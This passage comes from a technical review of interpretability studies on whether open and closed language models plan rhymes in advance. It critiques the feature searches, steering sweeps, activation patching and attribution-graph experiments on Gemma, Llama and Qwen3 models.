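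Finding sound and compulsion features in the circuit also doesn't show that they selected the word, because the circuit may include nearly every feature that was active. The couplet up to "crunchy" is roughly 25 tokens long, and according to the paper's appendix, 32 features are active per token in each layer. Over 26 layers, that makes about 21,000 active instances, fewer than the circuit reportedly contains. Extra formatting tokens in the prompt could account for the difference. If these figures are even roughly right, the circuit includes nearly everything that was active, so the first step probably didn't discard an important "habit" feature.

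The better evidence is that the features that promote "habit" take effect late. The paper reports only its conclusion here, without probabilities for the couplet, steering strengths or examples of steered lines, so it is hard to judge how close any feature came to passing.

### Plans the first criterion would miss

Future-token encoding works well when the plan is for a specific word, but it would probably miss a plan for a sound. For example, a feature at the newline token might stand for the "-it" rhyme, with "it", "bit", "fit", "hit", "kit", "lit", "pit", "sit", "wit" and "quit" as its ten highest-scoring tokens. That feature could cause the line to end in "habit", but the search would drop it before anyone steered it because "habit" is not in its top ten.

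Models do store rhymes in this way. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models represent the rhyme "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the tokens that activate such features most are often fragments of words. The "/t/" and "/et/" features in Gemma's own circuit look similar. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the "it" sound at the line break made the model write "jaguar" instead of "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues don't report the matching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which would suppress the sound features at the line break and test whether the second line still rhymes with "grab it". Their result is therefore almost no evidence against the carried-sound hypothesis.

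The encoding test could also miss a plan spread over many features. If thirty features each raised the score of "habit" slightly, their combined effect might be large even though the word wasn't in the top ten for any of them. Steering in clusters doesn't solve this, because the clusters include only features that have already passed the encoding test.

Even a feature for exactly the right word might fail the encoding test, which ranks features by how much they directly raise the word's score. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "rabbit" features at the line break are separate from the "say 'rabbit'" features that later lead the model to output the word. The earlier features don't have to raise the score of "rabbit" directly, and doing so would be unhelpful, since the word is not due for another six words. The test is therefore better suited to finding the "say 'rabbit'" kind. For a different task,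 Hanna and Ameisen use a more lenient rule, accepting a feature if it promotes the planned word or if the word appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most.

The autoencoders limit the search further. They cover only the outputs of the MLP layers, so a rhyme that an attention head copies to the newline token would be visible only after an MLP layer had processed it. They were also trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Nainani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such features usually transfer to the instruction-tuned version, but acknowledge a possible mismatch.

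Missing features can't fully explain why the search found no plan, because the autoencoders do have features that promote "habit". The model uses them at the end of the line, and if it had also used them at the line break, the search should have found them. A dictionary of this size may still lack features for many words. In a different dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, also with about 426,000 features, Jacopin found only 287 whose highest-scoring token was a clean English word.

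### Plans the second criterion would miss

Precursor influence excludes any plan that doesn't change the next token, but the researchers repeat the search at every token, which makes the condition less restrictive. A plan that doesn't affect "A" but changes "tasty treat" would fail at the first token and could pass at the second. The plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably pass too, because suppressing "rabbit" changed "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". It would fail at "His" if that word stayed the same, but all three conditions hold at "like".

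The criterion requires a plan to change at least two tokens before the rhyme, both the next token and another between it and the rhyme. If suppressing "habit" changed only "crunchy" and the last word, the feature would fail at every step. When "crunchy" is the next token, there is no token between it and the rhyme left to change.

The criterion also rejects forward planning without backward planning, as when a model chooses "habit" at the line break but then writes the same line about carrots that it would have written anyway. Nainani and colleagues make the working assumption that planning for a later token affects the tokens in between. The first step of their search builds in this assumption. It starts from the features that explain the next token, so the researchers have no reason to include a stored word that doesn't influence that token.

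Such a case would still matter for when the model chooses its rhyme. The observation that "habit" features have an effect only at the final token is evidence against it, at least for a plan held in those features, but doesn't rule out a word stored in some other form.

### One couplet

Nainani and colleagues say the experiment covers several rhyming couplets, but they report results only for the carrot couplet. The detailed examples in their appendices are all Python programs, and they mention a single poem prompt when discussing limitations. Their conclusion that the model improvises is therefore based on one second line from one model.

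One negative result would not be surprising even in a model that often plans. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary about 70 times as large and found planned words in only about half of their poems. The carrot couplet is a favourable case because it has so few rhymes, but a smaller model could improvise here and plan elsewhere.

The search can return a positive result, since it found planning in 13 of 60 Python tasks that Gemma 2 2B Instruct had solved. In one of them, the model was already preparing to write "sort" when it wrote the name of the list to be sorted. A program often needs one exact token, which suits the encoding test, whereas several words can rhyme with "grab it", so the model may store only the sound they share.

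Later experiments on open models partly support this finding. Jacopin found that injecting a rhyme feature at the newline token has no effect in Gemma 2 2B, which is consistent with there being no plan at that token. However, Maar and colleagues could redirect the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line. They steered towards representations of whole rhyme families, which a search for the word "habit" would probably miss.

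## Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B: injecting a rhyme at every position

In Anthropic's position sweep, injecting "green" changed the end of the line only when the injection was at the newline token. In April 2026, Jacopin published the closest copy of that experiment on open models, in a paper about "prolepsis", Jacopin's term for an early decision that later layers never correct. The experiment used Gemma 2 2B and the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, with features from public cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin originally presented the results as a replication, but revised the paper in July and withdrew much of the original interpretation in a longer follow-up in September.

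### Poems that stop one word short

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B are base models, which continue text but aren't trained to follow requests, so asking them for a couplet doesn't work. When the prompt was a single line of verse, they never rhymed. Putting a finished couplet first, to establish the pattern, raised the rhyme rate to 78 per cent.

The prompts have four lines. In the main Gemma example, the first couplet ends in "night" and "light", and the second reads "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". The prompt stops there, with a space as its last token, and the model should add a word that rhymes with "about", such as "out".

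This leaves the model with only one word to choose. The sweep can still test whether the newline token influences that word, but it can't show a model choosing earlier words to lead to an ending. The model also didn't write the fourth line, so any plan it formed at the newline token might have suited a different line.

Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing a graph back from "rabbit". Jacopin had no tools for doing this with the public transcoders on a consumer graphics card, and started from the features instead. Jacopin compared the vector each feature writes with the model's vector for every word in its vocabulary, kept the features that matched a clean English word, and used a pronouncing dictionary to group those words by sound. For Gemma, this gave 98 words in 35 rhyme groups, one of which consists of "found", "round", "around" and "ground". Llama had only 28 words in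 12 groups.

This search, like the encoding test that Nainani and colleagues used, is more likely to find "say 'rabbit'" features and could easily miss equivalents of the "rabbit" features on the newline token.

### From "out" to "around"

In the Gemma example, Jacopin subtracted two features for "-out" words and added one for "around", one token position at a time. Without steering, the model gives "around" a probability of about 5 in 100 million. Steering at 31 of the 32 positions left the probability near that level, while steering at the last position raised it to 0.457. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, that jump requires the score of "around" to rise by almost 17 relative to the scores of other tokens.

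Steering at the newline token before the fourth line, six tokens earlier, had no effect. The sweep therefore has a single sharp peak, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but at a different position.

In the worked example for Llama, lines ending in "tree", "free" and "sea" are followed by "There is so much we cannot". Subtracting features for words such as "he" and "we" and injecting "that" gave "that" a probability of 0.777, again only at the last position. The documentation for Jacopin's code, *candle-mi 0.1.14*, lists 0.69 for the same kind of run, and Jacopin attributes a drop of this size to changes in the underlying software.

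The wider sweeps combined four prompts per model with all the other rhyme groups or words that the search found. Jacopin counts an effect as detectable if the highest probability in a sweep is more than ten times the median across positions.

| | Gemma, 426,000 features | Gemma, 2.5 million features | Llama, 524,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and injection pairs | 136 | 264 | 44 |
| Highest probability at the last token | 95 | 164 | 36 |
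| Detectable effect | 82 | 132 | 33 |
| Detectable effect, highest at the last token | 82 | 132 | 33 |
| Injected word reaches a probability of 10% | 9 | 16 | 3 |

The detectable effects all occur at the same location, but most of the injections would hardly ever change the text. Only 28 of the 444 pairs gave the injected word at least a 10 per cent chance.

The share of pairs that peak at the last token, between 62 and 85 per cent, measures something different from the 70 per cent success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported over 25 poems, though the April paper described the two as a match. Lindsey and colleagues counted lines that ended in the injected word. A pair in Jacopin's sweep can count even if the word's probability rises only from one in a billion to one in a million. The 9 pairs out of 136 that reached 10 per cent would be a closer comparison, but even that is a much easier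 standard than ending the line with the word.

### Why a peak at the last token says little about planning

Adding a direction for "around" at the last position raises that word's score almost directly. If the direction were added at any earlier position, attention heads would first have to carry its effect to the last one.

We would therefore expect a peak at the last token whether the model had chosen "out" at the line break or had not yet chosen a word, so the peak doesn't show when the model makes its choice. To test for planning, an experiment needs to find an effect from injecting the rhyme several words before the end of the line.

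Random features also peak there, which supports this explanation. They are far weaker than the "around" feature, though. None of the ten that Jacopin tried in Gemma raised the probability of the word it most promotes above 4 in a million.

A coding error produced what looked like direct evidence of a choice in the original paper. The paper reported activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 for three rhyme features in Gemma at the last token, but its code fed the transcoder the residual stream from just after each MLP layer instead of just before it. With the correct input, all three activations are exactly zero.

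Jacopin confirmed the error by reconstructing the MLP layer's output from each input. At layer 25, the reconstruction from the correct input had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output, while the reconstruction from the other input was worse than predicting zero everywhere. The error doesn't affect the steering results, because they depend only on the features' output vectors.

Their interpretation changes, however, because none of the features that Jacopin "suppressed" was active at the last token. Subtracting them pushed the model away from "-out" words but did not suppress anything, so no part of Jacopin's sweep is equivalent to suppressing the active "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

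### What happens at the newline token

According to the revised account, the newline token has no causal effect on the rhyme in either model. Over all 444 pairs, steering at a newline token never raised the injected word's probability above 3.3 times the sweep's median, whereas the peak in the main Gemma example is about ten million times its baseline.

Many of the features first write so late in the network that few or no layers of attention heads remain to carry their effect to later tokens, which weakens this evidence. Gemma's layers run from 0 to 25, and the "around" feature first writes at layer 22. If Jacopin injects it at the newline token, only attention heads in layers 23 to 25 can carry it to the end of the line. For "that" in Llama, only one layer of heads remains. The worked example for the larger Gemma transcoder injects "can" at the last layer, so the word could not have reached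 the final token.

A feature from layer 16, with nine layers of attention above it, also had its largest effect at the last token, so the small number of attention layers above layer 22 doesn't fully explain the result. But if heads in the middle layers normally read a plan from the newline token, injecting "around" at layer 22 would come too late to affect them.

In the follow-up, Jacopin also cut the poems off after the third line, steered at the newline token and let the models write the whole fourth line. In Gemma, 703 of 720 lines then began with "around", compared with none normally. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in a rhyme that fit the poem. In Llama, 470 of 540 lines began with "that".

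The injection was strong enough to affect the text, but it changed the next word instead of the rhyme. Lines ending in a word from the "around" group increased from 21 to 38 out of 720, but that count includes lines that repeat the injected word. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" at the line break made most lines end in "green". The different results could reflect a difference between the models or between the features. A feature that makes a model say "around" immediately is a poor tool for testing whether the model can plan to say it later.

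Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require the researcher to choose any features. Jacopin also tested Gemma with pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of line three, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin then replaced the residual stream at one poem's newline token with that of the other, at every layer, and had the model write line four.

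Without patching, 357 of 1,260 lines (about 28 per cent) rhymed with the third line. If the newline token alone determined the rhyme, roughly the same share of patched lines should have taken the other poem's rhyme. Only 11 patched lines did, compared with 4 unpatched lines, and 384 patched lines kept the original rhyme. The sample was large enough to detect the new rhyme in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines.

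The newline vectors differed between the paired poems, with a cosine similarity of 0.925, so they contained some information about the last word of line three. Gemma apparently didn't use it to choose the rhyme. This is good evidence against both the early-word and carried-sound hypotheses at the newline token, but it doesn't rule out a choice stored earlier, on the first rhyme word.

Llama has no matching result, because it rhymed on at most 8 per cent of the prompts suitable for this test. The claim that its newline token is inert therefore depends on the steering experiments and on a count of active features for one poem. In that poem, features pointing to the coming rhyme made up 1 per cent of those active at the newline tokens and 2 per cent at ordinary words in the middle of a line. Jacopin describes a plan at the newline token as "not recovered" rather than refuted. That wording seems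 right for Llama and perhaps a little cautious for Gemma.

### Six methods that scored zero

Before developing the search for rhyme groups, Jacopin had tried six other ways of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B:

1. Inject the features that were most active at the supposed planning site.
2. Inject the features whose written vectors best matched the target word.
3. Choose features by combining those two criteria.
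4. Hold the chosen features at high values across several layers.
5. Add a steering vector computed from the difference between two rhyme groups.
6. Replace the whole residual stream at the planning site with one from a poem that called for the target rhyme.

None of these methods made the target word the model's first choice. The steering vectors alone were tested 2,520 times, on 120 pairs of rhyme groups at seven strengths with three samples each. The April paper concluded that methods that work on the residual stream cannot detect planning, and that only steering with a cross-layer transcoder can.

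The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Four of the six methods already used transcoder features, and the second ranked them by similarity to the target word, much as the later search did to find "around". Jacopin also judged the successful method by a more lenient standard, counting any large rise in the target's probability. Most of those rises would have scored zero under the original rule. In separate work, Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with ordinary steering vectors.

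The failure of full activation patching is the hardest to explain. After the top layer, the vector at the last position alone determines the model's next prediction, so replacing it with the vector from a donor poem must produce the donor's prediction. Patching at lower layers is less certain to succeed because the layers above can still retrieve information from the original poem.

Other patching experiments show the expected pattern. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a task in which three models had to repeat a noun from an earlier sentence. Patching worked at the noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

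Jacopin reports in an appendix that the patch lowered the score of the model's natural first choice by 9.72 but never made the model produce the target word. Jacopin calls the causal effect massive and the intervention the strongest possible, but doesn't give the layer or the number of poems, or confirm that the donor poems themselves led the model to the target word.

The appendix's general explanations for the six failures don't fit patching either. One is that the transcoder's features aren't specific enough to select a word, but patching doesn't use features. Another is that the methods inject a new rhyme without suppressing the old one, but patching replaces everything at the chosen position.

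Several ordinary explanations remain. Jacopin may have patched a low layer, or a position before the last token. The donor poem may have led to a different word from the same rhyme family, which would count as a miss. The code could also have contained a bug, as an early version of the follow-up's patching code did until a control exposed it. *Test, then Route* (2026) copies the donor's last-token vector at one layer at a time and records the result for each layer, which would help to separate these possibilities.

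Even if a late patch at the last token had succeeded, it would not have shown planning, because it would only have transferred a prediction that the donor run had already made, perhaps at that same token.

### Layer 21, head 5

The April paper also claimed to have found the attention heads that carry the planned rhyme to the end of the line. Jacopin measured how much each head at the last token attended to the supposed planning site, with and without the change from "out" to "around". In Gemma, head 5 in layer 21 changed most, and its attention weight fell from 0.316 to 0.270. The same head changed most with the larger transcoder, but its weight fell only to 0.307.

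The result for each transcoder comes from one prompt. The starting weights are identical to four decimal places, so the two prompts are almost certainly the same. The second result is therefore hardly an independent confirmation of the first. In Llama, a different head changed most on each of five prompts.

Jacopin presents the finding as filling a gap that Anthropic had acknowledged, and quotes the phrase "invisible to our current approach". In the 2025 paper, that phrase appears in the passage on multilingual processing and refers to a circuit for finding opposites in French, not to poetry. The limitation also applies to the "rabbit" graph, which holds attention patterns fixed too, but the Gemma experiment doesn't remove that limitation.

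Head 5 in layer 21 comes too early to carry the injected word, because "around" is added at layer 22. The change in the head can only come from subtracting an "-out" feature in layer 16. The same problem affects a test of whether the model could reverse its decision. Jacopin injected "back" in layers 23 to 25, saw no change in head 5, and took this as evidence that the decision was irrevocable. But nothing added in those layers could have changed a head in layer 21 at the same token.

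The measurement may be more informative about late lookup. Jacopin places the planning site for this experiment at position 23. In the "about" poem, the newline tokens are at positions 9, 17 and 25, so the word "about" is at position 23. If the measurement used that poem, head 5 gives nearly a third of its attention to the first rhyme word just before the model chooses the second. Attention weights don't show what information a head passes on, but a model that looked up its rhyme at the last moment would need heads that attend to the earlier rhyme word like this.

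## Qwen3: tracing the rhyme with open-source circuit tools

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library for open models and the first public software for tracing attribution graphs like the one for "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen used it to look for planned rhymes in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They found that the models attend to the first rhyme word mostly when they are well into the second line.

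### An open version of the method

Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as their mentors. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers can use it to trace graphs for their own prompts, label and share the graphs in a browser, and modify features to see how the output changes.

The first release of the *circuit-tracer* library covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report that the library can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work stopped at two billion. A model's transcoders often take up much more memory than the model itself, so the library keeps large parts of them on disk and loads them only when they are used. Gemma 2 2B fits on a free Google Colab machine, and larger models need up to 40 GB of graphics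 memory. People who don't program can make graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, where users had made more than 7,000 by August 2025.

Each model needs its own transcoders. Qwen3's are per-layer, with 163,840 features in each layer. They are easier to train than cross-layer transcoders but give denser graphs. They may also be less likely to hide an intermediate step, such as a rhyme sound, because each feature writes only to its own layer.

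To demonstrate the library, Hanna and colleagues repeated one of the Claude experiments on Gemma 2 2B. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. Hanna and Ameisen's main test on couplets has the same design but uses rhyme sounds instead of states.

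### Rhyme features that fit imperfectly

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed what researchers had learned from such graphs. They noticed that models have features for spelling and sound, but these often match a rhyme poorly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appeared to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", alongside some for "-ent" itself.

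The group could not tell whether models rhyme this way. A model might combine several rough rules and choose the word that fits most of them. "Hunt" fits "-nt" and "men" fits "-en", but "sent" comes close to fitting both, so it would score higher than either word. Alternatively, the model may have a single representation of "-ent" that the transcoder has split into pieces.

Transcoders seem to do something similar with arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that models add numbers using a helix-shaped representation, but attribution graphs for addition show a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in a layer, but not the geometry of the layer's representations.

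The split matters less in an experiment that changes all the rhyme features together, because their combined effect on the network may be about right even if the individual features are artificial. However, the split makes the features harder to find, since a researcher has to recognise "-nt" and "-en" as parts of the same rhyme.

### Couplets from Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as coming of age and wildlife. Using new lines reduced the chance that a model would recall a famous couplet. They mention five couplets per prompt, which would give only 215 lines if they used each topic once, so they presumably used each topic several times.

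Each model then wrote a second line, taking the most likely token at each step. A program looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and counted an exact rhyme if the vowels and final consonants matched. Qwen3 14B rhymed exactly about 60 per cent of the time. If words that share only a vowel also count, such as "craze" and "page", the figure rises to about 80 per cent.

Smaller models were worse at rhyming. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 0.6B model ended its line with "they sing" and the 4B model with "doubt". The 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit."

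To see how the models rhymed, the researchers traced graphs back from the second rhyme word for up to 100 couplets per model, using only couplets the model had rhymed successfully. This makes sense for explaining how a rhyme comes about, but it means that the unsteered rhyming rate in the later experiments is 100 per cent by construction.

### From "stayed" to "laid"

One of the graphs comes from Qwen3 14B. The first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the model continued with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid."

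The features that matter at the end of the first line are end-of-line features, which mark where a line of poetry stops, and sound features, which represent either the vowel or the final "d" of "-ayed". The model then begins the second line with little sign of planning.

Later in the second line, near-end-of-line features become active. Hanna and Ameisen define these as features whose strongest activations mostly occur two to four tokens before a line break. If each word in the example is one token and the full stop shares a token with the line break, that range covers "where", "the" and "shadows".

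These features then direct attention back to the end of the first line. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a key computed there with a query computed at the current position. The researchers think the near-end-of-line features shape the query and the end-of-line features shape the key, so that the two match. The head then copies the sound features into the second line, where they stay active and raise the scores of rhyming words until the model writes "laid". End-of-line features then switch on again and the model ends the line.

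Standard English would use "lay" instead of "laid". The model may have had to use the wrong verb to make the rhyme because it had not prepared for it. But many people make the same mistake, and a model could also plan an ungrammatical ending.

Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, Hanna and Ameisen tested this part of the account by changing features and attention in the network.

| Change | Effect in models larger than 0.6B |
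|---|---|
| End-of-line features × 5, from two tokens into line two | the line ends early |
| End-of-line features × −5, after the second rhyme word | the line continues instead of ending |
| End-of-line features × −5, at the end of line one | fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Near-end-of-line features × 5, from three tokens into line two | the rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
| Near-end-of-line features × −5, throughout line two | fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
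| Five heads' attention moved away from the end of line one | rhyming falls well below 100%, but less than in the two rows above with negative multipliers and rhyme rates |

When the researchers increased the near-end-of-line features, the models sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This suggests the features signal that a rhyme is due. Reducing either kind of feature stopped most lines from rhyming but left them fluent, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the effect.

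The most specific experiment targeted attention heads. The researchers reduced the near-end-of-line features and picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell the most. Then, without changing the features, they redirected only those heads to the first token of the prompt, where heads often attend when there is nothing to retrieve. Rhyming accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features, but still far below 100 per cent. These heads evidently carry much of the rhyme information, and other heads or earlier copies of the sound may carry the rest.

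This mechanism is close to late lookup, except that the model can retrieve the sound a few words before it needs the rhyme, which leaves some room to prepare for the ending. The experiments don't test the newline token separately from the first rhyme word, although Ma and Rui found that patching the newline token has almost no effect on rhymes in Qwen3.

### Replacing the sound of the first line

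If the sound features control the second rhyme word, exchanging them for those of another couplet should change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen first needed a rule for finding these features automatically. They looked at the ten tokens that activate each feature most strongly and accepted the feature if:

- all ten tokens were shorter than five characters
- no single token appeared more than five times
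- at least seven began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant

Most of the features that pass this test are relevant to rhyme, but it misses many others.

For each couplet, the researchers multiplied the activations of the original sound features at the end of the first line by −3. They then added the sound features from a random couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their original activations. For example, an original feature with an activation of 2 would change to −6, and a new feature with an activation of 1.5 in its own couplet would be added at 10.5. They chose both multipliers by trial and error. The model then wrote a new second line.

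In the 8B and 14B models, about 40 per cent of lines ended in an exact rhyme for the new sound, and up to 60 per cent matched at least its vowel. The smaller models were harder to redirect. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the larger models normally rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time, which makes 40 per cent look fairly good. But they tested the intervention only on couplets that the model had already rhymed, so this comparison understates how often it could have succeeded.

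The incomplete set of features could explain many of the failures. If the rule captures the new vowel but not the final consonant, or leaves part of the old rhyme in place, the model might produce a vowel-only rhyme. The gap between 40 and 60 per cent is consistent with this explanation.

Hanna and Ameisen call the result forward planning. It fits their definition, but it doesn't show that the model had made a choice by the end of the first line. Changing the sound of "stayed" effectively edits the prompt, as patching "fear" over "fright" does, so a model that relied entirely on late lookup would also respond to the change.

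The result in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more informative in this respect, because the features represented words the model had not yet read. The Qwen3 graphs also start from the second rhyme word, but they mostly lead back to the sound of the first.

### Testing whether the line leads to the rhyme

Backward planning would require the sound features to also shape the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steering made the second line diverge from the original sooner than random sampling did, but in the 0.6B and 1.7B models it had no more effect than sampling.

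However, steering can change a line without making it lead better to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model complete each one while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line did lead better to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there than in the original line.

Suppose the researchers steer the "stayed" couplet towards "-ight" and the model writes "Hope flickers through the darkest night". (This line is invented for illustration.) The test would compare these two beginnings:

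- Original: "Hope flickers where the shadows"
- Steered: "Hope flickers through the darkest"

"Darkest" leads easily to "night", whereas "shadows" needs a verb such as "fight". So a model that plans backwards should produce an "-ight" word more often after the steered beginning.

The models found the new rhyme about equally often with the steered line and with the original line. The steered result adds little, since it largely repeats the last step of the forward test, with the same features, steering and preceding words. The result for the original line is new, because the model had written that line for a different rhyme. Qwen3 can apparently switch to a new rhyme at the last word without having prepared for it, as late lookup predicts.

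The researchers also had the model complete both lines without steering and counted how often it returned to the original rhyme.

| Second line without its last word | New rhyme, with steering | Original rhyme, without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original line | about as often as after the steered line | nearly 100% |
| Steered line | about as often as after the original line | nearly 60% |

The model had already completed the original line with a rhyme, so it was almost certain to do so again. This could explain why the original line seems to lead better to the original rhyme in the right-hand column. A fairer baseline would be another unsteered line the model wrote for the same couplet.

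The null result for the new rhyme is good evidence against strong backward planning, but the test could have missed a modest effect. Steering failed to produce an exact rhyme in most couplets, so it may never have directed many of the lines toward the new rhyme. Including those lines in the average would understate any preparation in the others. Strong steering at the last word could also have made the earlier words matter less, but the success rate was only about 40 per cent, so earlier words better suited to the rhyme could still have raised it substantially.

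The test also changes only sounds. Dozens of words may share a rhyme, so a model needs to prepare a line much less to end it with "-ight" than with "night". If a model had stored a specific word separately from its sound, the intervention might have left that word unchanged.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is absent, though they note that the results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favour its presence. However, Maar and colleagues used the regeneration test and found signs of backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3.

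### Features that promote one particular word

A few of the graphs for Qwen3 14B contain "say X" features, which promote a specific word instead of a sound. In a couplet ending "in the night", for example, a "say 'night'" feature is active before the model writes that phrase. A feature that promotes "night" after the model has written "in the" only helps choose the next word. If the feature is active earlier and makes "in the" more likely, the model is planning a few words ahead.

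Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features can affect the preceding words by moving them out of poetry. They used 100 fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, because a model probably isn't planning for any particular word there. For each model, they took the ten words with the most "say X" features and set those features to three, five or seven times their original activation. They then checked whether:

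1. the word appeared in the continuation
2. the text was coherent up to that word
3. the model had adapted the preceding words to suit it

In one story, a girl sees a cat and starts to follow it. Increasing the "night" features made the model write that she "saw a cat in the night" instead. Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases, the model wrote a short phrase that led naturally to the word instead of inserting it immediately.

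A program checked for the word, and Claude judged coherence. Claude agreed with human judgements on 80 of 100 examples, and most of the disagreements came from Claude missing incoherent text. The researchers judged adaptation by hand in a sample of the texts that passed both checks. They excluded any text identical to the unsteered version up to the new word.

Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even in Qwen3 14B only about 10 per cent of all continuations met the three conditions. The outcome also depended on steering strength. Too much steering could make the model force the word into an unsuitable sentence or write almost nothing but that word.

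These results show that a feature for a single word can sometimes produce a phrase leading up to it. They don't establish how often this happens in couplets, where such features are rare, or whether the features have the same effect at their normal strength. The phrases in these examples are also only a few words long. Preparing "in the night" is much less demanding than rewording half a line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when "rabbit" was unavailable.

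### Why planning might grow with scale

The larger Qwen3 models were easier to steer towards a new rhyme and more likely to adapt a sentence to a coming word. A simpler task was to choose "a" or "an" before a noun such as "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently well, and features for the coming noun helped them choose.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn and seldom useful. A model has to represent a future word and also learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs between tasks. Knowing that "accountant" needs "an" doesn't help a model build a line of verse that ends in "night". A small model may therefore reduce its training error in easier ways first. On this view, planning develops piecemeal instead of as one general ability, beginning with the common patterns that matter most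 for prediction.

The usual training method may also provide little incentive to plan. During pre-training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct preceding tokens, even if it predicted those tokens wrongly. If it fails to predict "dawn" in "and hoped that dawn would end the night", it still receives "dawn" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to find a rhyme for a badly constructed line of its own. Hanna and Ameisen take this argument from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). They add that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

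The couplet experiments are compatible with this explanation but don't test it directly. Larger models are also better at rhyming, so their greater response to steering may reflect better knowledge of sounds rather than more planning. The growth in adapted phrases is harder to explain that way, because the stories don't rhyme. To test the role of training, researchers would need to compare models of the same size, some trained only on existing text and others also trained on their own lines.

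## Twenty-three open models: steering the rhyme with one vector

All the studies so far depend on a dictionary of features trained for the model in question. Maar and colleagues changed the rhymes of 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without such a dictionary, using only averages of activations. They proposed the study on Manifund, where they estimated their computing costs at roughly 600 to 800 dollars. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave the project some early supervision and became a co-author, commented there that it is useful to check whether very simple techniques can reproduce a result found with very elaborate ones.

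The 23 models come in 12 sizes from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The researchers tested both a base version and an instruction-tuned version of every size except Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version.

### Ten rhyme families

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families: "-ing", "-air", "-ip", "-oat", "-ird", "-ee", "-ight", "-ake", "-ow" and "-it". The researchers used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. They steered each family towards two others, for a total of 20 pairs.

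In some rhyme families, too many of the training lines ended in the same word. If most of the "-ight" lines had ended in "night", for example, their average would have represented that word more than the sound. The researchers replaced the lines in those families by having a newer Claude model list 17 words and write five lines for each.

For one layer and one token position, the steering vector is

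**s** = 1.5 × (**m**<sub>target</sub> − **m**<sub>original</sub>)

where **m**<sub>target</sub> is the average activation over the training lines of the new family and **m**<sub>original</sub> is the average for the family of the first line. Whatever the two sets of lines have in common, such as a poetic style, cancels out. Adding the plain difference would move an average "-ight" line exactly to the "-ake" average, and the factor of 1.5 takes it half as far again. Maar and colleagues think the extra distance makes up for errors in estimating the averages.

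They added **s** at that one position and layer, then sampled a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines, giving 1,000 couplets per pair of families. They counted a couplet as a success if its last word was on a list of words in the new family. The most capable models needed very little training data. In tests on Gemma 3, a few examples, or even a single pair of lines, could be enough.

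### Steering at the first rhyme word

Steering at the last word of line one worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. With steering, the models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the expected rhyme without it. The rate was substantially lower for the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering.

These rates may be slightly too high, because for each model and pair of families the researchers tried every layer at both the last word and the newline token, then kept the combination that worked best. They describe a training set and a test set but no third set for making this choice, so that combination may have scored best partly by chance.

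The inflation is probably small. With 1,000 couplets and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If 100 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 2.5 standard errors, or 4 points, too high on average. The inflation could be somewhat larger because couplets that share a first line tend to resemble one another, but it would still be too small to make a vector with no effect look effective.

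A more serious problem is that success at this position is weak evidence of planning. Adding an "-ain" direction to "brick" in a low layer may simply edit the input, like patching "fear" over "fright". A model that didn't choose a rhyme word until the end of line two would still read "-ain" from the edited position and write "rain".

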